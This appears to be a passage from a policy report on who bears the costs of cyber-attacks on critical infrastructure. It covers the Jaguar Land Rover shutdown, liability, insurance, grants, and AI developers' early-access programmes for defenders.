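These figures come from a model, and the total may be too high. The Centre assumed production would recover at a steady rate from 8 October to early January, but The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact* reports that it was back to normal by mid-November. Assuming a steady recovery to mid-November instead would cut JLR's estimated losses by roughly £400 million, before accounting for any change in later catch-up production. Suppliers would have lost less too, so their share of the total may not have changed much. The estimate covers only organisations, so it leaves out any wages workers lost.

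The suppliers had no control over JLR's security. The company has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more below them. *Jaguar Land Rover*, a minister's statement to Parliament (McDonald, 2025), says the company directly supports about 34,000 UK jobs and another 120,000 in its supply chain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre reports that some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and that at least one took out a personally backed loan to stay in business. Nearly a month into the shutdown, the BBC's *More government help might be needed for JLR, says MP* reported fears that some suppliers would collapse within a week.

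The state took on part of the risk. On 28 September, ministers announced a guarantee that they expected to unlock a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion, to give JLR's supply chain some certainty (UK Government, *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). The business secretary, Peter Kyle, had to instruct the government's export credit agency to provide the guarantee because the deal fell outside the agency's normal lending criteria (Mahajan, 2025, *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*). In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the guarantee was partial.

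A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to repay, so the state had not spent the £1.5 billion. JLR had not yet borrowed any of it at the start of November, when *Suppliers angry as £1.5bn government support for JLR left untouched* (Jolly, 2025) reported the suppliers' reaction. According to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls' *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), Kyle replied that JLR had asked for the guarantee, that it could decide when to borrow, and that helping JLR was faster than helping its smaller suppliers directly. By then JLR was offering its own financing scheme to qualifying suppliers.

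Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, later called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had acted without clear criteria, according to TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework*. A large employer that expects similar help has less reason to pay for its own backups, though one rescue can't show that any company thinks this way.

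JLR bore a far larger share of the loss than the owner's 5 per cent in the invented example. When a carmaker stops production, it loses the price of every car it does not sell, while most of its customers can wait or buy another make. But water is cheap, and people can't do without it. If a customer pays about $1 a day for water, a day's outage costs the company about $1 in sales, but FEMA estimates that it does $138 of harm to the customer. The gap between the owner's loss and society's is therefore likely to be widest for basic services such as water, whose failure could also do some of the most damage.

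### Reputation, customers and liability

The invented example may make both sides look more careless than they are, because large attacks can cost their victims a great deal. JLR had recorded nearly £260 million of costs from the attack by the end of December 2025, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack*, and its sales that quarter were 39 per cent lower than a year earlier. US tariffs, weaker demand in China and the end of old Jaguar models caused some of that fall. Managers have strong reasons to avoid losses like these, even if they care nothing about their suppliers.

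Legal costs can be larger still. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis of AI-powered cyberattacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow reports that a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $575 million to $700 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Either amount would make hardening worth its cost in the example. Surnow also finds that major attacks can depress a company's share price for a long time, though small ones cause only brief dips.

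But the Equifax case and the Change Healthcare lawsuit that Surnow describes were both about stolen data. People whose records were exposed can point to a company that had a duty to protect those records, while a patient whose treatment was delayed by an outage at a claims processor may find it harder to show who was responsible and what harm the delay caused. Expected liability may therefore give owners more reason to protect records than to keep services running.

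Owners also face regulators' penalties. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the maximum fine for providers of essential services must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a utility with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €40 million. The threat would justify expensive hardening only if the utility thought a fine was likely and the rules required the hardening.

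Developers have also given up sales to prevent misuse. For the first two months, Anthropic let only about 50 critical infrastructure organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, and it later extended access to about 200. Surnow writes that this policy greatly reduced the number of customers Anthropic could serve. But the company's valuation and the demand for its other models rose after the announcement, so caution may have been good for business, although investors may equally have been responding to the model's capabilities. The restrictions also hindered defenders, because most small utilities could not use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

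It is much less clear whether a developer would have to pay for an outage. Surnow describes the law as unsettled, with cases against OpenAI still pending, and notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used Claude in a 2025 cyberespionage campaign. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $10 million a year that safeguards cost in the example. The developer would break even on those safeguards only if it saw nearly a one in three chance of having to pay for the whole outage.

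A court willing to make the developer pay would first have to establish which model the attacker had used. An attacker could use several, including one that runs on a private computer and leaves no record with any company. Kunreuther and Heal raise the same difficulty with airlines. After the destruction of Pan Am 103, forensic experts needed many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from.

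## What could make owners and developers act on harm they do not bear?

A government can use duties, liability and insurance mostly to make system owners and AI developers pay for more of the harm an outage does. It can also use public money and early access to models to make preventing the outage cheaper for them.

### Duties on owners

A binding duty makes the owner weigh the cost of hardening against a fine or the loss of its licence. It can also change a price regulator's decision, because it is hard to stop a utility from charging customers for something the law requires.

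US water utilities show that a legal duty achieves little when few owners expect an inspection. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70 per cent of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were breaking basic parts of the law on risk assessments and emergency plans. In 2023 the agency had tried to add cybersecurity to the states' routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan after three states sued with support from water industry associations.

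The main objection is that an owner can comply without becoming any safer. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports a security company's warning against confusing compliance with safety. If the company is right that 42 per cent of the flaws have no fix, a duty to install every available update would leave those flaws in place. A utility also can't protect internet connections that contractors may have set up without its knowledge.

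Regulators can answer much of this objection by requiring owners to restore a service and letting them choose how. For example, they could require a water utility to restore safe water by hand within 24 hours and to prove in a drill that it can. The utility could then train operators, buy a spare pump or disconnect a controller whose flaw has no fix, whichever is cheapest. But a town that can't afford any of these will fail the drill however well the regulator writes the rule.

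### Liability for developers

Liability for outages could give AI developers more reason to improve their safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, if they expect to have to pay. Fining a water company gives them no reason to change their models.

Legal scholars often start from the principle in Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a water utility can block a certain attack by spending $10,000 to disconnect its pump controllers from the internet. The AI developer can also block it by making its model refuse some requests, but would lose $5 million in legitimate business. If fewer than 500 utilities use these controllers, disconnecting them all is cheaper, so the utilities should bear the cost. Above 500, the developer should bear it. With 3,000 utilities, for example, disconnecting would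 cost $30 million. A court hearing a case about one utility might compare $10,000 with $5 million and place the cost on the utility, even when so many others are exposed that the developer could avoid the harm more cheaply.

The principle is harder to apply when both sides should act. In the previous section's example, hardening and safeguards were both worth the cost for society as a whole. But if the law split the loss equally, only the owner would act, because hardening would remove much of the risk that made safeguards worth buying for the developer.

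Courts usually deal with such harm through negligence, under which a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Owners and developers then each have a reason to take care even if the other already has. However, victims get nothing if both were careful, and a court has to decide what counts as reasonable care for a model released, say, three months before the attack. No ruling yet seems to show whether the threat of liability changes how developers release models.

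Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay the rest. The idea comes from US state guaranty associations, which use money from other insurers to pay a bankrupt insurer's customers.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the responsible developer can pay only $40 billion. Three other developers, which account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risk among the three, would cover the remaining $60 billion by paying $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. If the third had halved its risk beforehand, it would have paid about $6.7 billion. Friedman expects developers to watch one another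 more closely, share safety tools and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund, as many large US law firms have done.

The obvious objection is moral hazard: a developer may take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman replies that the scheme could start only after the responsible developer had run out of money, and that developers can already leave victims with damage they cannot pay for. But he worries that if a developer went bankrupt, its staff and technology could end up with a less careful one, so he also considers a fixed threshold and loans that the responsible developer would have to repay.

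Shared liability would do little about most of the outages in this report. A leading developer could probably pay for a $1 billion outage by itself, so its rivals would owe nothing. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. The scheme's members would also have little influence over a foreign company that publishes a capable model for anyone to download.

### Insurance

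Insurance can change an owner's decision through the premium. If an insurer cuts a utility's premium by $200,000 a year for testing its manual controls, the manager has a reason to run the test. But an ordinary policy covers the utility's own losses, so the discount reflects those losses and not the harm to the town. Insurance therefore protects the public most when the law already makes the owner pay for harm to others.

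Insurers also struggle with losses that happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects claims of $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the utilities use the same controller and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion. If investors charge 5 per cent a year to provide it, that alone costs $500 million a year, five times the expected claims. The insurer will probably limit its cover instead.

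War exclusions reduce insurance cover further. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several Western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. Courts in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not apply, and the two sides later settled. But since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An owner near the top of a consequence ranking may therefore have a policy that excludes the attack that would do the most harm. If AI lets criminals carry out attacks that once took a government's resources, insurers and owners may also argue for longer about who was responsible.

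A government can bring insurers back by promising to pay part of very large losses. Congress created such a backstop for terrorism in 2002. Once insured losses from a certified attack exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 per cent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, with an annual cap of $100 billion for the whole programme.

The same promise gives insurers less reason to reward prevention. Suppose insurers pay the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss and the state pays 80 per cent of the rest. The insurers pay $2.8 billion. If better backups had halved the loss, the insurers would have paid $1.8 billion, so they would have saved only $1 billion from a measure that saved society $5 billion. The government can correct some of this by charging for the backstop and accepting only owners that pass a recovery drill. It has to agree these terms in advance, which ministers had not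 done when they guaranteed Jaguar Land Rover's loan.

### Public money for hardening

Public money matters most to owners that would protect their systems if they could afford to. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, as saying that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors.

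Larger utilities can be short of specialists too. After five US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers, the head of a security company described a water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looked after everything from email to the treatment plant's controls. He said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that such utilities need direct funding, shared tools for detecting attacks and regional help. Although he may hope to sell some of those tools, one person still can't watch a treatment plant all night.

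Texas and the White House began testing this kind of help at the end of August. MeriTalk reports that their programme, Project Watershed 250, offers water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, calls for federal support to strengthen defences at large utilities and give small ones hands-on help. It is too early to tell whether Project Watershed 250 has shortened any outages.

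Grants can pay for work some owners would have done anyway, and new equipment does little good if nobody maintains it. A government can reduce the first problem by asking richer owners to pay a share, and the second by funding shared staff for several utilities. It would still have to choose among applicants. Stupak says the United States has about 100,000 water districts. Grants for all of them would cost $5 billion at $50,000 each, or $2 trillion at $20 million each.

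Some of the money could come from data centre companies rather than taxpayers. Participants at the conference where Stupak spoke suggested encouraging these companies to help, since their buildings need local water for cooling. An AI developer may have a commercial reason to protect a small waterworks that supplies one of its data centres, but it has no such reason to help the next town. Governments may also have a strategic reason to invest in resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that limits the damage from AI incidents could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first. He supports the argument with hypothetical scenarios, so it does not provide an estimate of the return on that investment.

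### Early access for defenders

Early access to an AI model makes it easier to find software flaws before attackers do. It changes what software makers and system owners decide, because they learn what needs fixing. It also changes what the AI developer decides, since the developer gives up some sales while it limits who can use the model.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The first group, in April 2026, included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). In June Anthropic added organisations in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many of them maintain software that other organisations rely on.

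The first results came in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

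By October the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches so far. Dividing patches by flaws would give a misleading repair rate, because the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and one patch may fix several flaws.

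OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives verified defenders access to the company's cyber models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that by September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI then promised $1 billion of subsidised access and support over about six months, with priority for organisations that have limited security resources, including water systems, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks.

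OpenAI also reports some completed repairs. *Daybreak* (2026) says a five-day effort with several open-source projects found hundreds of possible problems and led to dozens of accepted patches. After attacks on US water systems, teams with access to Daybreak developed patches and confirmed they worked while the water kept flowing. OpenAI does not say how many utilities this involved. The repairs in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* are easier to check. Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a company's router software. The company released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

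Critics see these programmes partly as advertising. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a public relations success and objects that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic kept the details to itself. Anthropic replies that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is reasonable for recent discoveries but less convincing once the usual 90 days for repairs have passed. An independent auditor could check the repairs without publishing the flaws.

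### Why repairs take longer than discoveries

Both developers now say that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. Mozilla could repair Firefox quickly because it writes the code and can send updates straight to users. A flaw in a waterworks' controller has to pass through more hands:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the controller's maker.
2. The maker writes a patch and tests it on the equipment.
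3. The utility finds out whether it owns that controller, and where.
4. Engineers choose a time when they can stop the pump, install the patch and check that the pump still works.
5. They keep a way to reverse the change if it doesn't.

A model can speed up the first two steps considerably and help staff search their records in the third. It can't supply a spare pump to run while engineers work on the main one. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that the real challenge is deploying patches without causing new problems.

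Fixes to open-source software stall earlier, because volunteers often have to review each report. Anthropic says several maintainers were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic's open-source work by November, with 217 listed as fixed. Later that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 flaws and 629 confirmed patches. The two counts seem to use different definitions, but even by the second, maintainers had fixed only about one flaw in eight.

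Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a list of owners that had a patch but no one to install it. OpenAI says only that many of the utilities, local governments and banks it wants to help have limited staff. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that many of these organisations need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect, which free access to a model doesn't provide. OpenAI plans to train some public-sector and water defenders through a national information-sharing centre, but Help Net Security notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many will be in the first group.

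The number of unrepaired flaws also overstates the danger. Jay Gazlay, an official at CISA, says in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* that most flaws "can be safely ignored". He advises agencies to start with internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers have already exploited. For a waterworks, the ranking also depends on whether the affected controller could stop the town's water or only turn off the car park lights.

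### Resilience or restrictions on AI?

If owners need years to repair their systems, governments might try to hold back the models instead. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to Thompson, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience should be the priority.

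Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect restrictions on AI to keep growing. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up within months. To keep an AI ability scarce, a government would also have to control downloadable models, and perhaps license each release.

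Kapoor and Narayanan also cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools have long worked on a scale no person could match, and defenders used them to make software safer without a ban. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. A similar period could do more harm now that hospitals and power companies depend on the same networks.

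Much of the disagreement is about how much a delay of a few months would help. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. Suppose every waterworks shuts down for repairs once a year, with the dates spread evenly. If a patch is ready at the start, a three-month delay would let a quarter of them install it, and a 12-month delay would let all of them. A browser company might need only a week. How much delaying a model helps therefore depends on how quickly owners can use the time, and a delay achieves little if nobody has paid engineers to do the work.

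Kapoor and Narayanan accept modest measures that give defenders time, such as voluntary tests before release. Under Glasswing, Anthropic similarly held back a model while selected defenders used it. Ji and Lohn also regard restrictions as temporary, and mention that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then revoked them.

The case for tighter restrictions is stronger where recovery can't undo the harm, as in a deadly epidemic. Kapoor and Narayanan would respond to biological risks with measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These would help against misuse of any model, but only if they are in place before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs, which is one reason restrictions look attractive.

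For power, water and payments, resilience therefore seems the better long-term investment, with limited delays to give owners time to build it. For biological misuse, giving up restrictions before the other defences are working would be risky. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues likewise add societal resilience to their research priorities while keeping work on safer models.

### Matching the measure to the owner

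A consequence ranking can help a government decide who should get which measure. The owners in this invented example differ in how much harm their failure would cause and how much they can afford.

| Owner | Harm if it fails | Duty | Public money | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional electricity company | Very high | Restore power within a set time and prove it in drills | Little, because it can raise bills | In the first group |
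| Small waterworks that supplies a region's only large hospital | High | The same for water, once help has arrived | Equipment and shared staff | Through a regional security team |
| Maker of a controller used in 3,000 plants | High, because the plants could fail together | Repair flaws for as long as plants use the controller | None | In the first group |
| Chain of car washes | Low | Ordinary law | None | Models on public sale |

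Early-access programmes already give some weight to the consequences of an attack. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test is sensible for a software supplier, but no town's waterworks could meet it, so the small waterworks in the table would need one that also considers who depends on it and how long repairs would take. OpenAI asks organisations that want subsidised access what they protect (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*), so it could use a ranking to choose among them.

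Owners would have to share facts they now keep to themselves: which services depend on them, how long recovery takes, which parts have no spare and what software their equipment contains. Gazlay recommends that agencies keep full inventories and require suppliers to list the components in their software. Developers would have to tell owners what a new model can do, when they plan to release it and which kinds of attack they have seen.

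*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their crisis plans in advance. A developer might promise to warn water utilities 60 days before releasing a model that can attack industrial controls. A utility might promise to disconnect its remote controls within two days of a warning and send operators to the site. By comparing the plans, the registry's staff might discover that 20 utilities all intend to hire the same contractor.

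Nobody seems to have tested such a registry for frontier AI. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing, and taking a deposit from organisations that fail to act as promised. Companies might resist, he explains, because vague plans leave managers free to change their minds and preserve their bargaining power with regulators. A government that wants specific plans may therefore have to make filing them a condition of its grants, and ask developers to make it a condition of early access.
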